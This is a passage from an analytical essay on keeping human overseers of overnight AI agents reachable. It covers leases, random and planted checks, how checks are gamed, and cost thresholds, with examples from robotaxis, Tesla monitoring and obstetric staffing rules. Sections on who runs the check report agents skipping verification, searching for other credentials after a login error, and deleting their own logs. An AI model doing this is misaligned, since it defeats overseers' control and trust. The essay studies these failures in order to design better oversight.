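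Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is fair, but the cars' built-in fallback made things worse, because dozens of cars waiting at junctions can close a neighbourhood, where a single car would only be a nuisance. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is badly suited to this.

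Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so managers can act before a backlog builds up. Its product director explained at a hearing that the company can also tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, after which the cars don't need to send requests at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also reported at the hearing more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

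Programming the cars not to request human help shortens the queue without adding staff, but it also removes a human check when the roads are unusually chaotic. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can manage, though Waymo's account does not include the share made without help. The company also declined to tell the city when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

The next test came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered for fireworks. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that Waymo had placed an employee in the city's emergency centre, limited where passengers could order cars, and had a team ready to take manual control. Cars began to stall more than two hours before the show. Several ran out of battery, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic. In a letter quoted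 by ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor wrote that the manual overrides had reportedly not worked as designed.

The December changes helped little here because the problem was caused by crowds rather than dark signals. Koopman told the Times that such cars often don't recognise they are in trouble, so they don't ask for help, much like the agents in the accidents described earlier.

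### Duties to keep a person contactable

Germany made a contactable person a condition of driverless operation in 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle must maintain a stable radio link to the supervisor. If the link breaks, the vehicle must enter the lowest-risk state, normally by stopping somewhere safe, and the supervisor must then contact the passengers without delay.

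California's rules focus on calls from the emergency services. Companies must answer these within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order cars out of an emergency zone, according to the California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that companies must provide two-way communication links and access to a manual override. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also announced training and licensing standards for remote staff. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* records, three days before the fireworks.

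Neither law fully covers what went wrong in December. Waymo blamed a backlog of requests, not broken links, so the German fallback might never have been triggered. California's 30-second limit would have outlawed the long waits on the hotline, but it applies to calls from emergency workers, not to requests from the cars. The companies also have no shared standard for link quality. Senator Markey's office investigated seven operators and found that the delay between car and remote staff varied and that each company apparently decided for itself how much delay was safe.

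An agent should start its fallback when it hasn't received a useful answer in time, whether because the network has failed, the overseer is asleep or 40 other agents are ahead of it in the queue.

### Permission that runs out

In computing, a lease is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. An agent whose access is leased can lose it without anyone having to send an order to stop. Computer scientists developed leases in the 1980s so that a file server would not have to wait forever for a computer that had crashed. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a related idea, a shutdown timer.

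For the billing job, the lease could use the same figures as the checks during the run:

```
Each time the overseer confirms:  set the clock to 0
At 30 min (renewal interval):     ask the overseer to confirm again
At 50 min (grace period ends):    start no new step; halt at the next safe stopping point
At 55 min (hard limit):           the database refuses the agent's password
```

A safe stopping point is a moment between steps when the data are consistent, for example after the agent has converted a whole table.

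The 55 minutes are within the 60-minute harm time for invoices deleted at 3:00. But the nightly job overwrites the last backup at 4:00, so invoices deleted at 3:31 would be lost after only 29 minutes. A lease renewed at 3:30 would still be valid at 4:00, so the nightly job should wait for its own confirmation.

The lease can also fail if a step takes too long. Suppose that the colleague last confirmed at 3:00 and has since fallen asleep:

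| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:30 | The software asks for a renewal and gets no answer |
| 3:48 | The agent starts to convert a table, which takes 12 minutes |
| 3:50 | The grace period ends, but the next safe stopping point is at 4:00 |
| 3:55 | The database refuses the password, with the table partly in dollars and partly in cents |

To prevent this, the software should let a step begin only if it will finish before the hard limit. The agent would have had to start this step by 3:43. The company also has to split up any step that takes longer than the lease.

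The database has to enforce the limit, because an agent can't be relied on to check the time. Suppose the agent confirms at 3:54 that its lease is valid, and its computer then freezes for ten minutes. When the computer recovers, the agent sends the deletion it had prepared. If the database checks the lease as each command arrives, it refuses the deletion. Otherwise the deletion goes through at 4:04, nine minutes after the agent should have lost access.

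A person, not the agent's software, must also renew the lease. Cloudflare's platform shuts down an idle agent after about 70 to 140 seconds unless a regular signal, called a heartbeat, resets the timer. The agent's own program sends that signal, so it shows only that the software is running and doesn't show whether anyone is supervising it.

A 50-minute lease would have expired too late to save Summer Yue's inbox, so overseers still need a halt command, with the lease as a backup for when nobody issues it.

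### Overseers fail together

The San Francisco power outage made help harder to get just as demand for it rose. It knocked out traffic signals and cut power at some of Waymo's facilities. Calls to 911 rose about 40% above the daily average and calls to the fire department rose 58%, so the people who might have moved the cars were also busy.

AI agents can also need help at the same time. In the previous section, ten agents whose questions arrived independently waited an average of 12 minutes for an answer. If all ten use the same cloud database and it fails at 3:00, they all ask at once. At 6 minutes per question, the overseer answers the first at 3:06 and the last at 4:00. The average wait rises to 33 minutes, and only three of the ten get an answer within the 20-minute deadline. If the failure also stops the service that alerts the overseer, none of the agents gets an answer.

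This makes tests on quiet days misleading. Suppose that a company sends its overseers test alerts on ordinary days and they answer 99% of them in time. On five days of the year, because of public holidays, storms or large outages, they would answer only 50%. Averaged over all 365 days, availability is still 98.3%. But if half of the real alerts come on those five days, the overseers answer only about 75% of them in time:

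0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50% = 74.5%.

A company can predict some of the days when an overseer may be hard to reach. Matthew Raifman, a transport researcher at Berkeley, told the Times that Waymo's failures in July were foreseeable, because large crowds are normal in a big city. A company can avoid scheduling a billing migration for a holiday night, and it can choose a backup overseer who depends on a different power grid and phone network.

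To prepare for unpredictable emergencies, San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city. A company that runs agents could hold a similar drill by sending ten realistic alerts at once on a holiday evening and counting how many the overseer answers usefully within 20 minutes. If the overseer answers three, the company could let three agents work on live data on such evenings and have the other seven work on copies.

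## How availability checks are gamed, and what resists it

A drill should count useful answers because a reply alone proves little. A check can record a pass when nobody is in a position to help, and this can happen in three ways:

- Reflex: a person answers without thinking, as the train crew at Beresfield probably did.
- Cheating: a person arranges for something else to answer, such as a script that replies "OK" to every message.
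- Self-interest: whoever runs or records the check gains from a pass. This could be a user in a hurry, an employer who would otherwise have to pay for a second overseer, or an agent that its developers trained to finish tasks.

An overseer who answers checks by reflex and an employer who records a pass whatever the answer are different problems and need different remedies. A harder question may make the overseer think before answering, but it won't stop the employer from recording a pass.

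### Drivers who learned the timing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, has seen drivers develop the reflex. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two field studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but the driver had to pay attention throughout. The car checked this only with a sensor that detected small turning forces on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, the car showed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel. If the driver ignored the reminder, the car sounded alarms, and eventually it stopped and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

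Over just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They typically responded within three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, drivers learned how long the car would wait before escalating. The rate of escalations fell by 64%, but this did not mean that drivers had become more attentive. Reminders became 26% more frequent, and in the seconds around them drivers more often looked away, let go of the wheel and did other things.

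In the other study, 29 people drove a Volvo whose system required hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off. Drivers in the last group had the newest attention reminders but were still distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, which covers an earlier study, reports that signs of inattention in drivers using Volvo's system more than doubled over the first month.

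These samples are small, and the Tesla researchers could not say how the changes affected safety. But drivers learned from the reminders to nudge the wheel, which was what the sensor measured.

### Weights, doll heads and sunglasses

Some Tesla drivers avoided even the nudge with weights that attach to the steering wheel and imitate the pull of a hand. In 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told the maker of one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. Checking more often doesn't help, because the weight passes every check.

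Tesla later added a camera that watches the driver, and drivers found new ways to cheat. Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla* (2026) and InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* describe owners who fooled the camera with a doll's head. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that others hang a folded banknote over the lens.

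A check can also fail without any cheating. *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* (Hughes, 2026) reported that sunglasses hid a sleeping driver from the system on a Canadian mountain pass. Many people drive in sunglasses, so this driver may not have meant to fool anyone. A safer system would count the check as failed when it can't see the driver's eyes, as UN Regulation 157 does when the camera stops working.

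Nobody knows how often driver monitoring fails. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) cites an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often it does.

Tesla had already tried to fix the problem with a recall in December 2023. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The recall, a software update for about 2 million cars, made warnings larger, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended repeat offenders from using it for a week.

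Four months later NHTSA opened a review of whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, but without mileage figures these do not show whether the crash rate changed. Stronger evidence came from a test in which NHTSA's engineers obscured the camera in an updated car and could find no difference from the old software in when the warnings began. Drivers also had to switch on one of the changes, and could switch it off while driving.

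By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay attention. The same month, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new American cars (Ro, *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, 2026). It still sells Full Self-Driving, which is more capable but also requires an attentive driver. NHTSA is investigating how that system performs in poor visibility and whether it breaks traffic laws.

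In September 2026 the congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA how well Tesla's driver-monitoring camera works when it is covered or the driver wears sunglasses. His question suggests that NHTSA had not yet published a verdict. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) also objects to a message that Teslas reportedly display: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". A company that sells a driving system has a commercial reason to keep people using it, even when its camera has just found the driver unfit to supervise.

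### Approval out of habit

Computer security has a similar problem, made worse by attackers who exploit it. Many companies protect accounts by requiring the owner to approve a prompt on their phone before anyone can log in. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger one prompt after another until the owner gives in. In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's systems this way when a contractor who had turned down earlier requests accepted one.

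Microsoft estimated that year that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If every further prompt had the same chance of success, 50 prompts would get past about 40% of users:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39.

The usual remedy is number matching. The login screen displays a number, and the account owner has to type it into their phone. An owner who isn't trying to log in can't see the number, so a reflex tap no longer works. Microsoft made this compulsory for prompts in its Authenticator app in May 2023. Measured effects are hard to find, so the case for number matching rests mainly on this reasoning. An attacker can still phone the owner and read the number out. An overseer's check could use the same method by displaying a number beside the agent's latest changes, so that the overseer would at least have to open the right page to type it in.

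The best measurements of approval by habit come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, to find out whether people were reading the requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

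The testers may have been less careful than engineers working on their own systems, since they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an automatic check the default. That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that it missed, which would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. A company that adds an inattentive person to a good filter may therefore gain little protection while believing it has a second safeguard.

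Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This isn't strictly comparable with the rejection rate for single commands, because plans involve more matters of taste. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more when asked about the work as a whole, which favours a few substantial checks over many small ones.

### What each kind of proof shows

The table sets out what a check on an overseer can establish, from the weakest proof to the strongest.

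| What it shows | Example of a test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The device is online | The phone automatically confirms delivery | The phone is in an empty room |
| A person is present | Somebody taps the screen | A flatmate tapped it |
| It is the right person | Fingerprint, face or PIN | The overseer is barely awake |
| The person is awake | They type in a new number within two minutes | They know nothing about tonight's job |
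| They are informed about this task | They answer a question about the agent's latest changes | The halt command doesn't work |
| They can stop it | They halt the agent in the middle of a task | They may misjudge the next problem |

Passing a stronger test doesn't guarantee passing the weaker ones. Anyone holding the colleague's unlocked phone could halt the agent, even someone who knows nothing about the job. Summer Yue was the right person, awake and well informed, but could not use her phone to stop the agent. A check before work starts therefore needs to combine several tests, such as a fingerprint, a question about the plan and a trial halt.

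WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys and security keys, distinguishes user presence from user verification. A test of user presence shows only that somebody interacted with the device, typically by touching it, so anyone holding the device can pass it. User verification also requires a PIN, fingerprint, face scan or something similar, which the device checks itself. The website receives confirmation that the check succeeded, but not the fingerprint.

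Neither test measures attention. A colleague can unlock the phone with a thumb while half asleep, and two people who share a PIN look like the same user. WebAuthn does prevent a script from passing by resending an earlier reply, because each request contains a new random value that the device must sign.

### Checks at random times

Random timing makes a check harder to prepare for. Suppose that an overseer is absent for 20% of the night and that the software sends 10 checks at independent random moments. Each check has an 80% chance of finding the overseer present, so the probability of escaping all ten is

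0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

The result depends heavily on the number of checks and the amount of absence:

| Share of time absent | Escapes 4 checks | Escapes 10 checks | Escapes 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 20% | 41% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | Almost never |

The billing job has four checks a night. If they came at random times, an overseer who was absent 20% of the time would pass all four on 41% of nights, but would have a 1% chance of passing every check five nights in a row. Random checks are therefore better at detecting repeated absences than at ensuring that the overseer is reachable on any particular night.

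The calculation assumes that an absent person always fails a check. If the overseer is drowsy rather than absent, and answers half of the checks by reflex, the chance of getting through ten checks undetected rises from 11% to 35%. If a script answers, the chance is 100%. A 20-minute response deadline also raises the chance, to about 16%, because somebody who sleeps for two hours of a ten-hour night can still answer a check that arrives in the last 20 minutes of the nap.

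Regular checks are better than random ones at detecting a long nap. If replies are due at once, a check every hour on the hour will always catch a two-hour sleep, whereas ten random checks miss it 11% of the time. But an overseer who knows the timetable can leave for 12 minutes between checks, ten times a night, without failing one. A good compromise is one check at a random moment in each hour, plus a few extra checks at any time. The extra checks are needed because someone who answers at 11:05 would otherwise know they are free until midnight.

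### Questions, planted tests and drills

A question about the current run, such as the invoice count suggested earlier, is harder to answer by reflex. The overseer should have to type the answer, because a guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. The overseer might pass the question to another AI system, and a company would struggle to detect this remotely. A correct answer also shows only that the overseer looked at the run, and they could still miss a mistake in it.

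Planted tests measure whether an overseer would notice a problem. Airports use software that adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. This shows how many threats each screener catches. It also makes threat images less rare, which helps because people often miss things they seldom see. In a laboratory search task published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A later study by Wolfe's group found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

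Hsu and colleagues suggest planted tests for banks. In the billing job, such a test could be a routine-looking proposal to delete 300 valid invoices, which the software would block even if the overseer approved it. The software should reveal the test immediately afterward so that nobody investigates a problem that doesn't exist.

One overseer will see too few planted tests for a precise score. An overseer who catches 8 out of 10 might have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. A company should therefore collect results over several months before judging a person, though it can judge the system sooner by pooling results from all its overseers.

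Unannounced drills test more of the system than planted proposals do. On a night the overseer doesn't know in advance, the company sends a realistic alert and measures the time until the agent has halted. Such a drill can reveal a silenced phone, an expired password or a broken halt command that a planted proposal might miss. In American airport tests that ABC News reported in 2015, undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past security in 67 of 70 attempts. Some hid items on their bodies, and planting fake images in baggage X-rays could not have tested whether staff would find those.

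### Who runs the check and keeps the record

Drills work only if the people being tested don't know about them. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that in 2003 and 2004, officials at San Francisco's airport tracked undercover testers on surveillance cameras and warned screeners that the testers were coming. Managers who answer for the results have a reason to warn their staff. An employer has a similar reason to overlook missed checks if acknowledging them would mean paying for another night shift.

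An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests how much auditors' independence can help. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report a false reading below the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

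The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most, but a company could still apply all of them to checks on its overseers. Somebody outside the team would pick past nights at random, compare the recorded replies with login records, and receive the same pay whatever they found. They would phone the overseer about a run of replies that each took exactly three seconds, because those replies may be automated.

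An agent should not run or record its own check, for much the same reason. If its developers rewarded it for finishing tasks, training may have favoured ways round anything that blocks a task, including this check, even if the agent has no plan to deceive. Anthropic describes an agent that, after its software release failed a preliminary check, tried again with an option that skipped verification. Another agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials.

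Even an agent with no such tendency is a poor judge of its own supervision. If it has misunderstood the job, it may ask the wrong person or put a misleading question to the right one. It may also be able to alter the log, as the Codex agent reportedly did when it deleted its own records. A separate program should therefore schedule the checks, send the questions and store the answers where the agent can't change them. The agent could ask for extra checks, since it may be the first to notice a problem, but it should not be able to skip one or answer for the overseer.

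Anthropic's automatic approval check similarly uses a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the check performed worse on a set of real overreaching actions.

Even with separation, the check missed 17% of the 52 actions in that set, in most cases because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. An availability check could make a similar mistake by counting a message about another project, such as "sounds good, talk tomorrow", as confirmation for tonight. It should accept only a reply to the specific request.

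### The burden on the overseer

Strict checks collect personal information. A record of when and how quickly someone answers during the night may reveal when they sleep, whether they are ill and perhaps whether they have been drinking. A camera would reveal far more. EU law requires a new car's drowsiness and distraction systems to process data inside the vehicle, keep no more than they need and give outsiders no access. An auditor of overseers needs some history, but the time, result and response time of each check would be enough. The company could delete these after a few months and never collect video.

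People may also defeat a check because it annoys them. About half of the Tesla warnings in the IIHS study came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. That many needless warnings give a driver good reason to want a weight on the wheel to prevent them. Claude Code let users switch off its permission requests in the software itself. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests already off.

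Penalties for missed checks can also backfire, because an overseer who loses pay for each one has a reason to write a script that answers the checks automatically. If overseers can admit at 2 a.m. that they are too tired, without being punished for it, the company has an hour to find somebody else before the agent accesses live data.

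## What the rule costs, and which tasks justify it

A company that requires an overseer pays for one on every run, including the great majority that would have gone well without one. The costs are of five kinds:

- Delayed starts: if nobody can cover the billing job at 11 p.m., it starts at 9 a.m. and finishes ten hours later than it could have.
- Standby pay: at an illustrative $50 a night, a job that runs on 250 nights a year costs $12,500.
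- Disturbed sleep: if the agent needs help on one night in 50 but the phone rings on one night in five, nine calls out of ten wake somebody for nothing.
- Less careful tools: a developer whose agent refuses to start may give the passwords to another agent that has no start check, and perhaps no sandbox.
- Exclusion: a freelancer or the only programmer at a charity may have no competent colleague to call.

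The switch to less careful tools could cancel the rule's benefit. Suppose overseers prevent 60% of accidents and the less careful tool has three times the usual accident rate. If 23% of runs moved to that tool, there would be about as many accidents as with no rule. These numbers are invented, but American maternity care shows what can happen when a safety rule requires staff that many places don't have.

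### Surgeons "immediately available"

A woman who has had a caesarean can often give birth vaginally the next time, but labour may tear the scar in her womb, and the baby must then be delivered by emergency caesarean. A tear occurs in about 0.5% of attempts (Leeman and King, 2011, *Increasing Patient Access to VBAC*). In the mid-1990s the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) told doctors to encourage suitable women to try vaginal birth. In 1998 it said a doctor who could operate should be "readily available". In July 1999 it changed this to "immediately available", a standard that covered obstetric, anaesthetic and nursing staff (Rose, 1999, *ACOG Urges a Cautious Approach to Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery*).

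ACOG did not define "immediately". A later statement left the definition to be decided locally, based on a hospital's resources and location, according to Gerber and Romano. But many small hospitals have no anaesthetist on site at night. One of them, Sutter Davis in California, responded by requiring women to have repeat caesareans, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Some hospitals ban vaginal birth after cesarean*.

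The table shows the share of American women with a previous caesarean who gave birth vaginally. The figures for 1996 and 2006 come from Leeman and King, the one for 1999 from the CDC, the US public health agency, and the latest from the National Center for Health Statistics (2026).

| Year | Share who gave birth vaginally |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 28.3% |
| 1999 | 23% |
| 2006 | 8.5% |
| 2024 | 15.5% |

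The share was already falling before the 1999 guidance, by about 1.8 percentage points a year from 1996 to 1999. It then fell by about 2.1 points a year until 2006. In relative terms, the decline sped up from roughly 7% a year to 13%. Every state received the guidance at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

Doctors had other reasons to stop. Barger, Dunn and colleagues (2013) point out in *A survey of access to trial of labor in California hospitals* that a widely publicised study and growing fear of lawsuits preceded the new wording. Pinette and colleagues also found a marked fall when they compared births before and after the guidance. According to the review *Adjunct clinical interventions that influence vaginal birth after cesarean rates*, they attributed it to hospitals that could not meet the requirement, but also to women who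 declined after counselling and to unsupportive obstetric departments.

*Vaginal Birth After Cesarean in California* (Zweifler, Garza and colleagues, 2006) examined 386,232 births to women with a previous caesarean. After the guidance, the share who attempted a vaginal birth fell from 24% in 1996–1999 to 13.5% in 2000–2002, but death rates among newborns and mothers did not improve.

This is weaker evidence against the guidance than it sounds, because the expected effect was tiny. Leeman and King give newborn death rates of 0.11% for attempted vaginal births and 0.06% for planned repeat caesareans. On those figures, the drop in attempts would have prevented about 9 newborn deaths in California in three years, out of roughly 260. It would also have caused about two more deaths among mothers, for whom repeat surgery is more dangerous. Neither change would be noticeable in the data. Birth certificates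 also don't record torn scars or brain damage, so the study could have missed a benefit.

A company will notice a deleted database at once, but may never add up the work its agents did not do because no overseer was reachable. Some of the harm from repeat caesareans is also easy to miss, because it comes years later. The risk that the placenta covers the cervix in a later pregnancy rises from 0.95% after one caesarean to 3% after three.

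By 2012 only 57% of California's maternity hospitals, and only 5 of the 37 rural ones, let women attempt a vaginal birth after a caesarean. The other hospitals were on average 37 miles from one that did. Barger and colleagues found that some hospitals refused even though they had the necessary staff, including 30 with anaesthetists on site around the clock. Nurses often explained that doctors were unwilling to stay for the whole labour. One hospital didn't want to give up operating time it needed for planned caesareans.

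Softer guidance did little at first. In 2010 ACOG kept the words "immediately available" but said that women could accept a higher risk if doctors explained it to them. Over the next two years, five Californian hospitals began to offer the choice and four stopped. In its next revision, ACOG (2017) wrote that "restricting access was not the intention" and acknowledged that nobody had compared different response times in detail. It advised hospitals without staff on hand to have a clear plan for gathering them, and suggested drills. The national rate has risen every year since 2016 but is still little more than half its 1996 level.

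Some women who have had a caesarean later give birth at home, where no surgeon is available. Macdorman, Declercq and colleagues (2012), in *Trends and characteristics of home vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, counted about 1,000 such births in 2008, compared with 42,000 vaginal births after caesarean in hospital. Grünebaum, McCullough and colleagues (2017), in *Serious adverse neonatal outcomes such as 5-minute Apgar score of zero*, found that serious harm to newborns was more common in the planned home births. These figures don't show how many of the women would have chosen a hospital that allowed them to try a vaginal birth. A company that introduces a start check should find out what its developers do after a refusal.

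The case is also a reason to state availability in minutes. Seventeen of the Californian hospitals let doctors be 20 to 30 minutes away during these labours, while others read "immediately" so strictly that they closed the service. A rule that only required an agent's overseer to be "available" would invite the same confusion.

### Asking early and working while the question waits

A missing overseer is less of a problem if the agent has other work to do in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models several agents that share one busy person.

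The model divides time into short periods. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information, such as the latest delivery date that a buyer will accept. In each period, it can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, keep working while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, questions and answers each add a penalty, and the aim is to minimise the total.

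The main result is that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an agent with none. An agent with no other work loses no working time by searching, so it may as well search first. For an agent that still has work, searching takes time from that work, whereas the person can answer while it continues. In one example, the person is available half the time and the records contain the answer half the time. Adding one period of other work makes it best to ask at once, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, so an agent that asks more questions may be the better one.

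The order in which the person should answer agents' questions depends on everything in the queue. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task.

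Wang and colleagues then designed a policy that charges each question for the delay it causes to other tasks. If two tasks have no other work left and only the person can resolve them, the charge is

lower of the two delay costs per period / probability that the person is available.

With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the charge is 1 / 0.5 = 2. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was 18% lower than the cost of always asking and 29% lower than the cost of searching once before asking.

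The policy was also tested with real AI agents that chose suppliers. When the person was available in a quarter of the periods and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11% less than one that ignored the other tasks. When the person was always available, the saving was 2% or less. Each condition had only ten sets of tasks, so the 11% is a rough figure, though it is close to the 9% the model had predicted.

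This suggests that under a reachability rule, an open question should delay only the steps that depend on the answer. The billing agent could review the old invoices at 10 p.m. with read-only access and ask about strange formats before the developer goes to bed. If it finds another problem at 3 a.m., it can send the question and convert other tables on the copy while it waits.

The model can't show which steps are safe to continue, because its agents never guess and never damage anything. It also treats each period's availability as independent of the last, but a developer who has gone to bed is unavailable for hours in a row. When the policy assumed that the person was available less often than they were, its cost was up to 10% above the minimum. A start check would help by giving the software a more realistic estimate for the night.

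### When an overseer is worth the money

An overseer is worth requiring if

chance that help is needed × chance that it arrives in time and works × loss avoided > cost.

Suppose 2% of runs need help and help succeeds in 60% of those cases, so the overseer prevents a loss in 1.2% of runs. Paying $50 for standby is then justified if the loss prevented would be at least about $4,200 ($50 / 0.012). If the job has to wait until morning at a cost of $200, the loss would have to be at least about $16,700.

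These thresholds rise steeply as harms get faster, because help is less likely to arrive in time. The success rates in the table are illustrative and assume an on-call overseer who needs about 25 minutes.

| Time until the damage is permanent | Chance that help works | Break-even loss, $50 standby | Break-even loss, $200 delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several hours | 60% | $4,200 | $16,700 |
| 45 minutes | 30% | $8,300 | $33,300 |
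| 15 minutes | 5% | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Seconds | 0% | None | None |

In the last row, no loss is large enough to justify an overseer on call, so the company has to block the action or require approval beforehand.

The 2% is a guess, and it is the least certain number in the calculation. If only one run in 500 needs help, every threshold in the table is ten times as high. A company can replace the guess with its own records after a few months, but until then it should try several values and see whether the decision changes.

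The calculation also leaves out the benefit of an overseer keeping the work moving. Suppose that on 30% of nights the agent has a question that would otherwise stop it until morning, at a cost of $200, and that the overseer answers 60% of these questions in time. That saves an average of $36 a night, which reduces the net cost of the standby to $14 and the break-even loss from $4,200 to about $1,200. The saving would be smaller for an agent with plenty of other work to do while it waits.

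### What an overseer adds to automatic safeguards

Automatic safeguards leave less risk for an overseer to deal with. If a failed migration would cost $100,000, an overseer with the same 1.2% chance of preventing it is worth $1,200 a night. If the company first makes a backup that it can restore for $3,000, the overseer is worth only $36 a night, less than the standby pay. The company should add the cheap safeguards first, then apply the formula to the remaining loss.

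| Safeguard | What it limits | What it misses | What an overseer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage outside the sealed-off computer | Jobs that need live data | Little, while the agent stays inside |
| Backup | Permanent loss of data | Sent emails, payments and changes made since the backup | A decision on whether to restore it |
| Spending cap | The bill from a runaway job | Cheap but destructive commands | A decision on whether the job deserves more money |
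| Automated monitor | Dangerous actions that it recognises, often before they run | Actions that it misjudges | Judgement in unclear cases, if there is time |

These safeguards work best when the agent can't change them. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a specification that lists what agents may do, with separate software to enforce it, so that safety doesn't depend on an agent's self-restraint. The design also pauses the work at checkpoints for a person's permission or advice, so an overnight run may still need a reachable overseer.

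An overseer also repairs damage that the safeguards don't prevent. When a monitor halts a migration halfway, someone may need to call the database host or warn customers about wrong bills. If that work can wait until 9 a.m., nobody needs to be on call overnight.

### The case for each side

Supporters of a broad rule can point out that accidents often hurt people who never agreed to the risk. None of the car rental companies hit by the PocketOS outage had chosen to run the agent. A company that counts only its own losses will require too few overseers. Automatic safeguards can also fail together. If the conversion program, its tests and the monitor's instructions all contain the same wrong assumption about invoices, the tests and the monitor may both pass a bad result that someone who handles the bills would notice. The rule also adds very little burden where a competent colleague in another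 time zone is already at work.

Opponents can answer that the obstetric guidance also seemed prudent. ACOG based it on expert opinion, and many women lost a reasonable choice. ACOG has softened the wording over the years, but that choice has only partly returned. The case for requiring overseers for agents is even weaker in one respect, because only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Nobody knows how many accidents overseers prevent. Standby pay for one nightly job comes to $12,500 a year, and the company might prevent more damage by spending that money on backups and passwords with narrower access.

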